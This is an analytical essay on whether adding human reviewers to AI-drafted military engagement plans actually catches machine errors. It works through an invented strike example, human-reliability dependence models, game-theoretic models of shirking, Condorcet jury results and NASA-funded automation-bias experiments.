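# Team review of automated engagement plans and the diffusion of responsibility

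## What an automated engagement plan is and who reviews it

Armed forces increasingly use software to propose which targets to strike, with which weapons and in what order. The output, called an engagement plan, pairs targets with weapons or units and sets out the timing and expected effects. The software that drafts all or part of the plan is a decision support system, meaning that people keep the formal decision. Each person or office that approves the plan records that approval in a sign-off, which lets the plan move to the next step.

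The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The usual answer to worries about machine error is that people will catch it. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes how software errors are often treated as non-critical because humans verify and validate each target. That reasoning holds only if the reviewers do catch the errors, and adding more reviewers helps only if the later ones catch what the earlier ones missed.

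### One plan, four sign-offs

In an invented example, software running overnight at a headquarters proposes a strike on a two-storey warehouse at the edge of a town, which it lists as an active rocket depot. The plan assigns one guided bomb with a delayed fuze, carried by an aircraft already due in the area, and sets the impact for 02:40 the next night, when the street is usually empty. It predicts that the strike will destroy the stored rockets and kill no civilians. The plan is based on some drone images, a little intercepted phone traffic and a fourteen-month-old database record that describes the building as a depot. None of the reviewers knows that the rockets are long gone and that a flour merchant now rents the building and sleeps upstairs with his family.

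The software has done several jobs here. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists among the uses of such tools sorting imagery and communications, comparing possible courses of action, and weaponeering, which is calculating what a particular weapon would do to a particular target. Older systems followed fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gave the same output, and an officer could check the result by hand. Systems built on machine learning extract patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. A reviewer who doubts the words "rocket depot, active" can't redo the calculation and has to check them against other evidence.

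Four people then approve the plan in turn. Their formal roles, described below, follow US targeting doctrine as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

The intelligence analyst certifies that the record identifies the target correctly. Her directorate develops targets, keeps the folder of evidence on each one and maintains the list of places that forces must not hit.

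The fires officer ("fires" is the military word for the use of weapons against targets) certifies that the weapon and timing are suitable. He checks whether this bomb with this fuze will destroy the rockets, whether the aircraft will be there at 02:40, and whether any friendly troops will be nearby. He usually belongs to the operations staff, who manage the lists of approved targets.

The legal adviser certifies that the attack is lawful, which means, among other things, that the building is a military objective and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Her formal role is to advise rather than approve, but in practice a plan is hard to get approved without her agreement.

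The commander certifies that the attack should go ahead. The decision and the risk are formally his.

Four people sign the plan, but each checks something different, and only the analyst directly checks the identity of the warehouse, which the plan gets wrong. The fires officer picks a fuze that suits a depot. The legal adviser weighs civilian harm against the advantage of destroying rockets. Both can do their own jobs flawlessly and still approve an attack on a flour merchant. Engineers call it redundancy when more than one person or device performs the same check, so that one can catch what another misses. This chain has redundancy on the warehouse's identity only if somebody after the analyst checks it again, and that depends partly on what each reviewer assumes about the others' work.

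### The targeting cycle

Real headquarters fit these approvals into a standard six-phase process, the joint targeting cycle. First, the commander sets objectives and guidance. Second, the staff develop and prioritise targets, giving the warehouse its folder and its place on a list. Third, in capabilities analysis, they match weapons to the target and estimate the effects. Fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. Fifth, the chosen unit plans and flies the mission. The sixth phase is an assessment of what the strike did. Phases can overlap, and the staff may repeat the cycle many times. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that US officers still learn these six phases, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses the same cycle with a slightly different name for the first phase.

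Dorsey finds that AI is used mainly in target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution. Dorsey and Bo (2025) go further in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, arguing from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets. If so, the software contributes before nearly every sign-off, and each reviewer starts from information it helped produce.

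Target development includes two formal checks, validation and vetting. Validation is compulsory. A board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when forces may fight. Vetting is optional. The commander can ask the national intelligence agencies for a view when a target carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw attention away from the risky cases. They also state that vetting exists to clarify risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The commander's responsibility is therefore supposed to stay the same after vetting, though commanders may not feel that it does.

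NATO allies disagree about who must review a target and what legal standard applies. NATO doctrine calls for a gender adviser to review targets before validation. The United States entered a formal reservation, stating that it has no such role in targeting and that its own doctrine requires review by intelligence, operations and a legal adviser. Under the NATO text, if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. The United States rejects any such legal presumption. Two allied lawyers could therefore both write "lawful" on the warehouse plan while applying different standards.

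#### The no-strike list and the collateral damage estimate

The no-strike list is one of two safeguards that matter for almost every plan. It records objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Intelligence staff are supposed to update it continuously. It can protect only objects that someone has added, and the flour store is not on it.

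A less obvious weakness is that an analyst who compares a proposed target with the no-strike list may think she is consulting a second source when both records are in the same database. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one national database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders as of 2018.

The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians and civilian property. Trained and certified staff produce it using the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since revised. If the forecast exceeds the limits set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Below those limits the commander decides, but the targeting doctrine does not allow him to decide on the number alone. Dorsey worries that decision support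 will instead reduce the judgement about proportionality to a quick calculation.

Errors in a plan also carry over into its estimates. In the invented case, the forecast of no deaths covers the neighbouring houses but leaves out the merchant and his family, because the record lists the building as holding rockets.

#### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting, in which the staff know about the target in advance and either schedule the attack or hold it ready until the target appears. Dynamic targeting is used for targets that appear during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. If a drone had spotted men unloading crates from a lorry at midnight, the staff would have run a compressed sequence of steps called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

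The same general standards of intelligence apply in both, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a dynamic target may get a less detailed description before the strike. Fewer people may also be involved. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out every step itself, with much less coordination and approval than usual. The figure of four reviewers therefore applies when there is time for a full review. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This seems most likely to be a problem with dynamic targets.

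### How reviewers miss a machine's error

A single reviewer can show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, the screen shows no warning about the age of the warehouse record, so the analyst never looks at the date. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite other evidence. For example, the analyst has last week's photograph, which shows a baker's van parked outside, but approves the depot as a target anyway.

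Commission errors can spread through a whole organisation. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, and even though the figures implied that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

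The Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipated a version of this problem in 2018. Their appendix on automation warns against the temptation to rely on it for targeting expertise. It gives the example of weather data that passes from one machine to another and reaches a user who does not know whether a weather specialist has reviewed it. The user may then make a decision about risk using wrong or outdated figures.

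When several people review the same plan, other problems can arise, which discussions of teams often lump together as "diffusion of responsibility".

Diffusion of responsibility, in the strict sense, means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act too. For example, the fires officer notices the baker's van and finds it odd, but says nothing, assuming that the analyst and the lawyer must have seen it.

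Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, an analyst who would spend twenty minutes on the folder as sole reviewer might spend five as one of four, even though she may feel just as responsible.

Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely. Even four conscientious people will all miss the flour merchant if they all read the same fourteen-month-old record. This is a shared blind spot, an error no reviewer can see because all of them use the same data or tool. The consolidation that Croxton reported, with one system in place of six or ten, may well provide better data, but it also leaves a reviewer who has doubts with fewer other places to look.

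The distinction between these terms matters because the remedies differ. Naming one officer who must raise any doubt about identity might end the silence over the van, but it would not correct the outdated record. A new photograph would correct the record but would not reduce the loafing. Blind review, a check made without knowing what earlier reviewers or the machine concluded, prevents one person's verdict from influencing the next, but blind reviewers who use the same database still share its mistakes.

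People also use "responsibility" in a fourth sense, the legal and moral one of who is answerable afterwards. Four signatures can make blame hard to assign even when every reviewer worked hard and independently, and having one person clearly to blame doesn't show that the plan was checked well.

### The question, stated exactly

Fix one machine error, such as the stale record. Let C(n) be the chance that a team of n reviewers catches it, where a catch means that somebody notices and the plan stops or changes before the attack. Noticing and keeping quiet does not count. The value of the nth reviewer is then

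C(n) − C(n−1).

If adding a reviewer doesn't change how the others behave, it raises the team's chance of catching an error by the chance that all the others miss it, multiplied by the chance that the new reviewer catches it given that they have missed it. This second factor may be much lower than the new reviewer's success rate when working alone, which is easy to use by mistake.

An invented example shows the difference. The analyst and the legal adviser, working alone, would each catch 60 of 100 stale records. If their misses are unrelated, the legal adviser finds 24 of the 40 records the analyst missed, and together they catch 84. If she works from the same material and misses everything the analyst misses, she adds none and the total stays at 60. If each relaxes because the other is there, and both now catch the same 50, the pair do worse than the analyst would alone, so a reviewer's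 value, as defined, can be negative.

How much an extra reviewer helps also depends on the error. A second fires officer might help a good deal in catching a wrong fuze setting, while a second lawyer would add almost nothing. For catching the stale record, the extra reviewer's rank and specialism may matter less than whether they check anything outside the database. C(n) also doesn't account for the time each review takes or the sound plans that reviewers wrongly stop, and a commander may have very little time in dynamic targeting.

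## What theory predicts when reviewers are added

In the simplest model of checking, each reviewer misses a fixed share of errors, and one person's miss has no bearing on the next person's. Suppose three people each miss 20% of stale records. Out of 100 such records, one reviewer leaves 20, a second leaves a fifth of those, which is 4, and a third leaves 0.8. If each of n reviewers misses a share m, the team's chance of catching the error is

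C(n) = 1 − m^n.

Engineers calculate the value of spare parts by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two independent braking circuits that each fail one time in ten. Both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third such circuit cuts total failure to one in a thousand.

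Unlike braking circuits, reviewers read the same files, know about each other and can decide how hard to work. Each of these differences violates an assumption behind the 0.8% figure.

### Dependence between reviewers

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for handling linked human errors, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). Let N be the chance that a reviewer misses an error when nobody else's work affects the review. If the previous reviewer missed the error, THERP replaces N with a higher figure that depends on how closely the two tasks are linked.

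| Dependence | Miss rate after a previous miss | If N = 20% | Errors that pass three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0.8% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 2.0% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 7.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

At high dependence, the same three people let through 7.2% of errors (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6), nine times as many as the simple model predicts. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence. At high dependence a is 50%, as if the next reviewer copied the previous miss half the time and made a fresh check the other half.

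Analysts judge the level of dependence from how close the tasks are in time, place and function. Two officers who read the same screen within an hour of each other might count as highly dependent, while an outside agency with its own imagery might count as having low dependence.

The percentages behind the formulas also rest on judgement. In a 1980 draft of the handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann explain that they first tried a logarithmic scale, but it gave joint error rates too low to believe. They then tried steps of a quarter, which left too big a gap between zero and low dependence. They settled on the present figures as "interim values", and Yang and Park note that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The 7.2% therefore illustrates how much dependence can matter and is not a forecast for a real headquarters.

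Yang and Park have begun to measure dependence directly, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed only once or twice, and the same student performed both actions. Two officers checking the same target folder may be more or less independent than one student's two actions.

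Herberger and Boring also describe negative dependence, in which one error makes a later success more likely. A visibly careless folder, for instance, might make the legal adviser check more carefully. THERP has no level for negative dependence. A newer NRC model starts from how a first failure changes the situation in which people carry out the next action. This seems to fit plan review better, because the analyst's certification of "rocket depot, active" changes the document the legal adviser reads.

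Swain and Guttmann point out that dependence lowers the overall chance of failure when every step has to go right, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases. It raises the chance of failure when one success is enough, as when a team is trying to catch a stale record and only one reviewer has to notice it.

### Errors that no reviewer can see

THERP's formulas still imply that enough reviewers will catch nearly everything, unless dependence is complete. A shared blind spot removes that comfort. Let s be the share of errors that are invisible to everyone, and v each reviewer's miss rate on the rest. If misses on the visible errors are independent, the share that passes n reviewers is

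s + (1 − s)v^n.

Suppose reviewers cannot detect 10 of every 100 errors because the only evidence is a single database that is wrong. Each reviewer still misses 20 errors, the 10 undetectable ones and 10 of the other 90. Two reviewers together would let 11.1 through, three would let 10.1 through, and a thousand would still let 10 through.

With two reviewers, the blind-spot example is hard to distinguish from high dependence. When one reviewer misses an error, the other also misses it 56% of the time in the blind-spot example and 60% of the time under the THERP formula. With ten reviewers, however, 10% of errors get through in the blind-spot example, compared with 0.2% under the THERP formula. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in voting theory, where groups with identical correlations between pairs of voters can have very different majority accuracies.

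Swain and Guttmann give an example of how one faulty source can make several pieces of work wrong. A technician adjusts three instruments using the same test equipment. If each adjustment goes wrong independently one time in 100, all three go wrong once in a million. But the technician may also set up the test equipment wrongly, about one time in 100, which would make all three adjustments wrong. They estimate that all three end up wrong about 500 times in a million. Nearly all of these cases come from small setup errors, because a large adjustment would make the technician suspicious. The warehouse's out-of-date entry is like a small setup error, because nothing about it looks odd.

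Large groups of reviewers have missed errors in practice. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that each reviewer was less careful because there were so many others. A common source of error, such as a drawing they all trusted, would explain the crash equally well.

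### Less effort per person

Suppose one person working alone detects a share d of errors, and each of two partners detects 25% less because the other is there. If their misses are independent, the pair detects

1 − (1 − 0.75d)² = 1.5d − 0.5625d².

A pair catches more than one reviewer working alone only when d, the lone reviewer's detection rate, is below 0.5/0.5625, or about 0.89. If a reviewer catches 80% alone, adding a partner raises the total to only 84%, compared with 96% if both worked at full effort. A reviewer who catches 95% alone does better without a partner, because the pair would catch about 92%. These results are sensitive to the assumption that each reviewer's detection rate falls by 25% in a pair. If it falls by 40%, the threshold drops to 0.56, and if it falls by half, a pair never beats one person.

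Reduced effort does more damage when reviewers are also dependent. If the reviewer who catches 80% of errors alone is given a partner, 12% of errors pass with high dependence but no loss of effort, and 16% pass with the 25% loss but no dependence. With both, 28% pass, which is worse than the 20% that one reviewer alone would let through.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, treats the loss of effort as a rational choice. Each team member pays for their own checking, while everyone suffers the same penalty if an error gets through. As the team grows, each person's checking matters less, so each person does less of it. Cheng proves that larger teams let fewer errors through only when the marginal cost of checking rises steeply enough as a reviewer's miss rate falls. (Formally, its elasticity with respect to the miss rate must exceed 1.)

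If every minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, a team of any size spends the same total time and misses the same number of errors. One analyst might spend twenty minutes on the folder, or four people might spend five minutes each. A larger team does better if each person's later minutes are less productive than the earlier ones, because a fresh reviewer then replaces a tired one. It does worse if the early minutes produce little, for instance because everyone has to read some of the folder before they can notice anything odd.

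### When everyone can leave the check to someone else

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled a starker choice in which each person either acts or doesn't, and linked it to diffusion of responsibility. If the model is applied to plan review, everyone gains b if at least one person checks, and checking costs c, which is less than b. A person who checks gets b − c for certain, while a person who doesn't gets b if any of the other n − 1 people checks and nothing otherwise.

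Suppose everyone checks with the same probability p. This is stable only if checking and not checking pay equally well, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better option. So

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)],

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the solution as

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)),

and the chance that nobody checks is (1 − p)^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

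If the effort of checking offsets a fifth of the benefit, a lone reviewer always checks. Two reviewers each check 80% of the time, and both skip it 4% of the time. With three, each checks about 55% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is about 9%. With four, that chance is about 12%, and it approaches 20% as the team grows further.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the players have identical costs and benefits, care only about their own payoff, and choose at the same moment without talking. Reviewers in a headquarters sign in sequence, but the model can still apply to them because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer opened the folder, so later reviewers can't tell if anyone has checked the plan.

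The model also assumes that any check will catch an error, so a single reviewer misses nothing and adding people can only increase the miss rate. Suppose instead that each check catches 80% of errors and that the cost of checking is still a fifth of the benefit of a catch. The same reasoning then gives a miss rate of 20% for one reviewer, about 6% for two, 12.5% for three and 16% for four. A second reviewer is therefore well worth adding, but a third undoes much of the improvement.

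For a reviewer, the expected benefit of opening a folder is the value of catching an error multiplied by the chance that the plan is wrong. If the software is usually right, that benefit may not justify the effort of checking, and a purely self-interested reviewer would skip the check even when working alone.

Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted. But the share of groups with no volunteer also fell, while the theory predicted a rise. Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, offering a benefit of 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered, compared with 20% to 23% in groups of 15 to about 100. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer, but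 every larger group had at least one.

One reason may be that some people like to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave participants the chance to compensate an unlucky group member. They estimated that 15% of people preferred to do it themselves when helping cost $4 and was anonymous, and 36% when it cost $1 and the group learned who had paid. A large crowd will almost certainly include someone like this, but a small team may not. If 15% of reviewers are like this, about half of all four-person teams would have none.

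### Sagan's argument against redundancy

After the September 11 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He pointed to reduced effort, which he calls shirking, and two other dangers.

An added component can break the whole system, which engineers call a common-mode error. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan imagines aircraft engines that destroy all the others in 40% of their failures, for example by catching fire. Suppose each engine fails on 10% of flights, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. An aircraft with one engine crashes on 10% of flights, one with two engines on 8.2%, and one with three on 11.5%. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. In plan review,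 the comparable danger comes from reviewers who can edit as well as approve. A reviewer who tries to correct a coordinate after the analyst has checked it can introduce an error.

Sagan's other danger is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. His example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint that failed. Managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their objections to a launch in freezing weather after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Other accounts of the decision focus on pressure to launch or the gradual acceptance of known faults.

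C(n) does not account for overcompensation because it takes a single error as given. If a fourth sign-off halves the share of errors that pass, but the staff respond by sending up twice as many doubtful plans, the number of wrong strikes stays the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff address a similar temptation with their rule that vetting must not be used to share the risk of a strike.

The size of these effects is an open question. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's curves depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84% effective, three are slightly less effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard lowered the others' effectiveness by 15% of its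 current level. Combined effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% cut, it approaches 100%.

Bunn also thought that adding guards could improve how each one performed. Some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an analyst who doubts a plan that the commander wants may find it easier to object with a colleague's support. But Bunn also cited evidence that some plants had strengthened security by making existing guards work longer hours. A headquarters that adds sign-offs without adding staff would likewise give the same people more work.

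*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer and reached a conclusion between the two positions. It found that common-mode error could make a growing guard force less effective. Shirking aggravated common-mode error, but on its own it wasted effort without reversing the gain from added guards. That last result depends largely on the simulation's assumption that no guard's effectiveness would ever fall below 55% of normal.

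### When extra judges help

The best-known argument for adding people is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. With three such jurors, each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

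In a chain of sign-offs, one refusal stops the plan. This catches 99.2% of errors in this example, compared with 89.6% under majority voting, but it also stops more sound plans. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, three reviewers who each hold a veto block 14% of them, while a majority vote would block less than 1%. A commander short of time may press reviewers to object less, which would lower the catch rate again.

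The theorem still holds when votes are somewhat dependent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes a 1992 extension by Ladha, who worked out how competent and how independent voters must be for the majority to be right more often than the average voter. Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups can raise accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), adding voters helps little when votes are highly correlated, and shared sources of information are one cause of correlation.

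Independence can therefore matter more than skill. Suppose the analyst misses 20% of stale records. Adding a second analyst who is just as good but tends to miss the same records lowers the team's miss rate to 12%. Adding instead a weaker reviewer who misses 40%, but whose misses are unrelated to the analyst's, lowers it to 8%.

Voting theorists also study shared outside influence, usually by adding an opinion leader who influences each voter. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into ordinary measures of correlation. In plan review, the software could be the opinion leader. Suppose each of three reviewers accepts its recommendation without question half the time and otherwise misses 20% of errors. Each reviewer then misses 60% of the software's errors, and 21.6% of those errors pass all three, even if the reviewers do not influence each other.

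A final verdict also leaves out how much the reviewers disagreed, which affects how likely the verdict is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. A commander who sees four signatures but not the reviewers' doubts cannot adjust for this difference.

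### What an observer should measure

Sign-off records alone can't show which model fits a headquarters, because a plan with an error that everybody missed looks the same in them as a sound plan. The observer needs plans with known errors, either planted in an exercise or identified afterwards.

To measure dependence, the observer counts how many of one reviewer's misses the next reviewer also misses. Yang and Park's formula then gives the degree of dependence:

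a = (j − wN)/[w(1 − N)],

where w is the number of errors the earlier reviewer missed, j the number both missed, and N the later reviewer's miss rate when working independently. If the analyst misses 20 planted errors, the lawyer misses 12 of the same 20, and the lawyer working independently misses 20%, then a is 50%, or high dependence. With only 20 misses to go on, chance could move the estimate a long way. N also needs its own test. Yang and Park had to borrow a standard value, because their data contained no action free of earlier influence.

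When reviewers share a blind spot, the catch rate stops rising as a third, fourth or fifth reviewer joins. The observer should therefore note which errors every reviewer misses, and whether evidence outside the shared database would have exposed them.

Reduced effort can be measured by having the same people review similar plans alone and in a team, and recording how long they spend and which sources they open. Testing for strategic inaction requires counting the plans for which nobody opened the underlying evidence and interviewing reviewers about doubts they kept to themselves. It also helps to record who corrected each error, as a separate NRC report does by distinguishing operators who correct their own mistakes from those whose colleagues point them out.

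Testing for overcompensation requires data on how many plans arrive for review and how good their evidence is on arrival, both before and after a new sign-off is added. The jury results are a reason to also count the sound plans that reviewers wrongly stop.

Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to collect this kind of data on guards, but he warned that the guards know when a test is under way and so probably shirk less. Planted errors in a targeting exercise have the same weakness unless reviewers receive them without warning among ordinary plans.

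## Experiments comparing crews with individuals

Psychologists have run a similar test with students at a flight simulator instead of officers at a headquarters. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work the agency funded in the late 1990s, describes one experiment with people working alone and another comparing pairs with individuals. Her collaborators included Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In both experiments, the researchers planted errors in an automated aid and counted how many the participants caught.

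### What one person misses

In the solo experiment, 80 students each flew eight short flights on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also watched a map and gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

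The aid did not alert students to six of the 100 events, and another six times it made a recommendation that the map or gauges contradicted. Each student therefore had six chances to make an omission error and six to make a commission error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were easy to see for anyone who was looking. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

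(The discussion in the NASA report puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leave 59% correct. The students' total scores only add up with the lower figure, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of the published study, also gives an error rate of 41%.)

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A tool can therefore raise people's total score while making them much worse at catching its mistakes, and a headquarters that tracked only the total would see only the improvement.

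On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much faith in the aid therefore doesn't seem to explain why they left much of the watching to it.

After the flights, a questionnaire asked how far the aid had let students "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The belief that the aid made responses more accurate had similar correlations, 0.44 and 0.59. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (The report's summary states the reverse, which doesn't fit its own negative correlations.)

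Skitka treats the off-loading answers as a measure of diffusion of responsibility, with the computer as the other person. On that view, the first officer to review a machine-drafted plan is already part of a team of two. The evidence is limited, though. With only 39 students, the true correlation between these answers and omission errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.65. Students who knew they had done badly may also have blamed the computer afterwards.

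### Adding a second person

There was reason to expect a second person to help, since two people have two chances to notice a silent gauge and people often do familiar tasks better when somebody else is present. But company can also distract, and earlier experiments had found that people put less effort into shared monitoring.

Skitka recruited 144 students for the crew experiment, of whom 96 worked in 48 pairs and 48 worked alone. Everyone flew four flights with the same kind of aid, again with six unannounced events and six wrong recommendations. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

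Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either, so C(2) − C(1), in the notation used earlier, was indistinguishable from zero. The abstract of the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error.

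The relevant comparison is between pairs and individuals within the crew experiment. These averages are not comparable with those from the solo experiment, which had twice as many flights and different instructions.

### How much weight the null result can bear

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that a second person adds nothing or that the experiment was too small to detect what they add. The NASA report gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, but its overall averages and spread allow a rough calculation.

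The overall miss rate for unannounced events in the experiment was 31%. If a person working alone missed events at that rate, and a second person checked just as hard with unrelated misses, the pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six instead of 1.85. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment had roughly a 93% chance of detecting a gap that large. The model in which miss rates multiply therefore looks wrong for these crews.

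The experiment could easily have failed to detect a smaller benefit. Under the nuclear engineers' formula for high dependence, a pair would miss about 20% of the events, or 1.2 out of six, which is a third fewer than one person misses. Most commanders would welcome that reduction, but the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting it, partly because six events per crew give a very coarse score, so chance and personal differences account for much of the spread.

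The co-pilot's role also made it hard to help the pilot. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. In that time the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the gauge and tell the pilot, who then had to press the button. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, the pilot could act on it before the co-pilot spoke. A legal adviser who doubts a plan usually has longer than ten seconds and can hold up the approval, so a second reviewer in a headquarters may have more influence than these co-pilots did.

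The experiment recorded only button presses, so its data can't show whether a co-pilot never looked, looked and kept quiet, or gave a warning that the pilot ignored. It also didn't vary the arithmetic, so nobody knows how much better the pairs would have done without it.

Other conditions of the experiment favored the pairs. Both people had the correct information on the screen in front of them, and the researchers had told them to trust it over the aid. The pairs had no shared blind spot, yet they still showed no clear advantage. The reviewers of the warehouse plan have a harder job because they do share a blind spot, and most of them, like the co-pilot, are also busy with a different task.

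### Bias training and the "Verify" prompt

The same experiment tested two simple remedies. For one, half of the crews and individuals saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid. The prompt made no significant difference to either kind of error. It could hardly have prevented omission errors, since it appeared only when the aid made a recommendation.

The other remedy was training, which came in three versions. One group was told they could check the aid's recommendations against the map and gauges. A second group was told they must check them. The third group was also told they must check, and was taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

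The group that learned about the bias made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for the group told it could check and 3.31 for the group told it must check. Omission errors did not change significantly.

Skitka reports that the bias training worked better than both other versions. The difference from the first group looks solid, since the gap of 1.25 errors is about three times its standard error. The gap of 0.72 errors from the second group could easily be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors, given the reported spreads and about 32 crews or individuals in each group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the full training package works than that the explanation adds much to a firm order.

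The best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, minutes after hearing about this mistake. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of routine approvals.

It makes some sense that training helped with only one kind of error. A wrong recommendation gives people something to check. When the aid gives no prompt, they have to keep looking on their own, and a lecture probably does little to help them do that.

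Three further experiments in the NASA report used written scenarios to examine whether people follow wrong recommendations because they dismiss the contrary evidence or because they never look at it. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Across 18 versions of the problem, they read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down.

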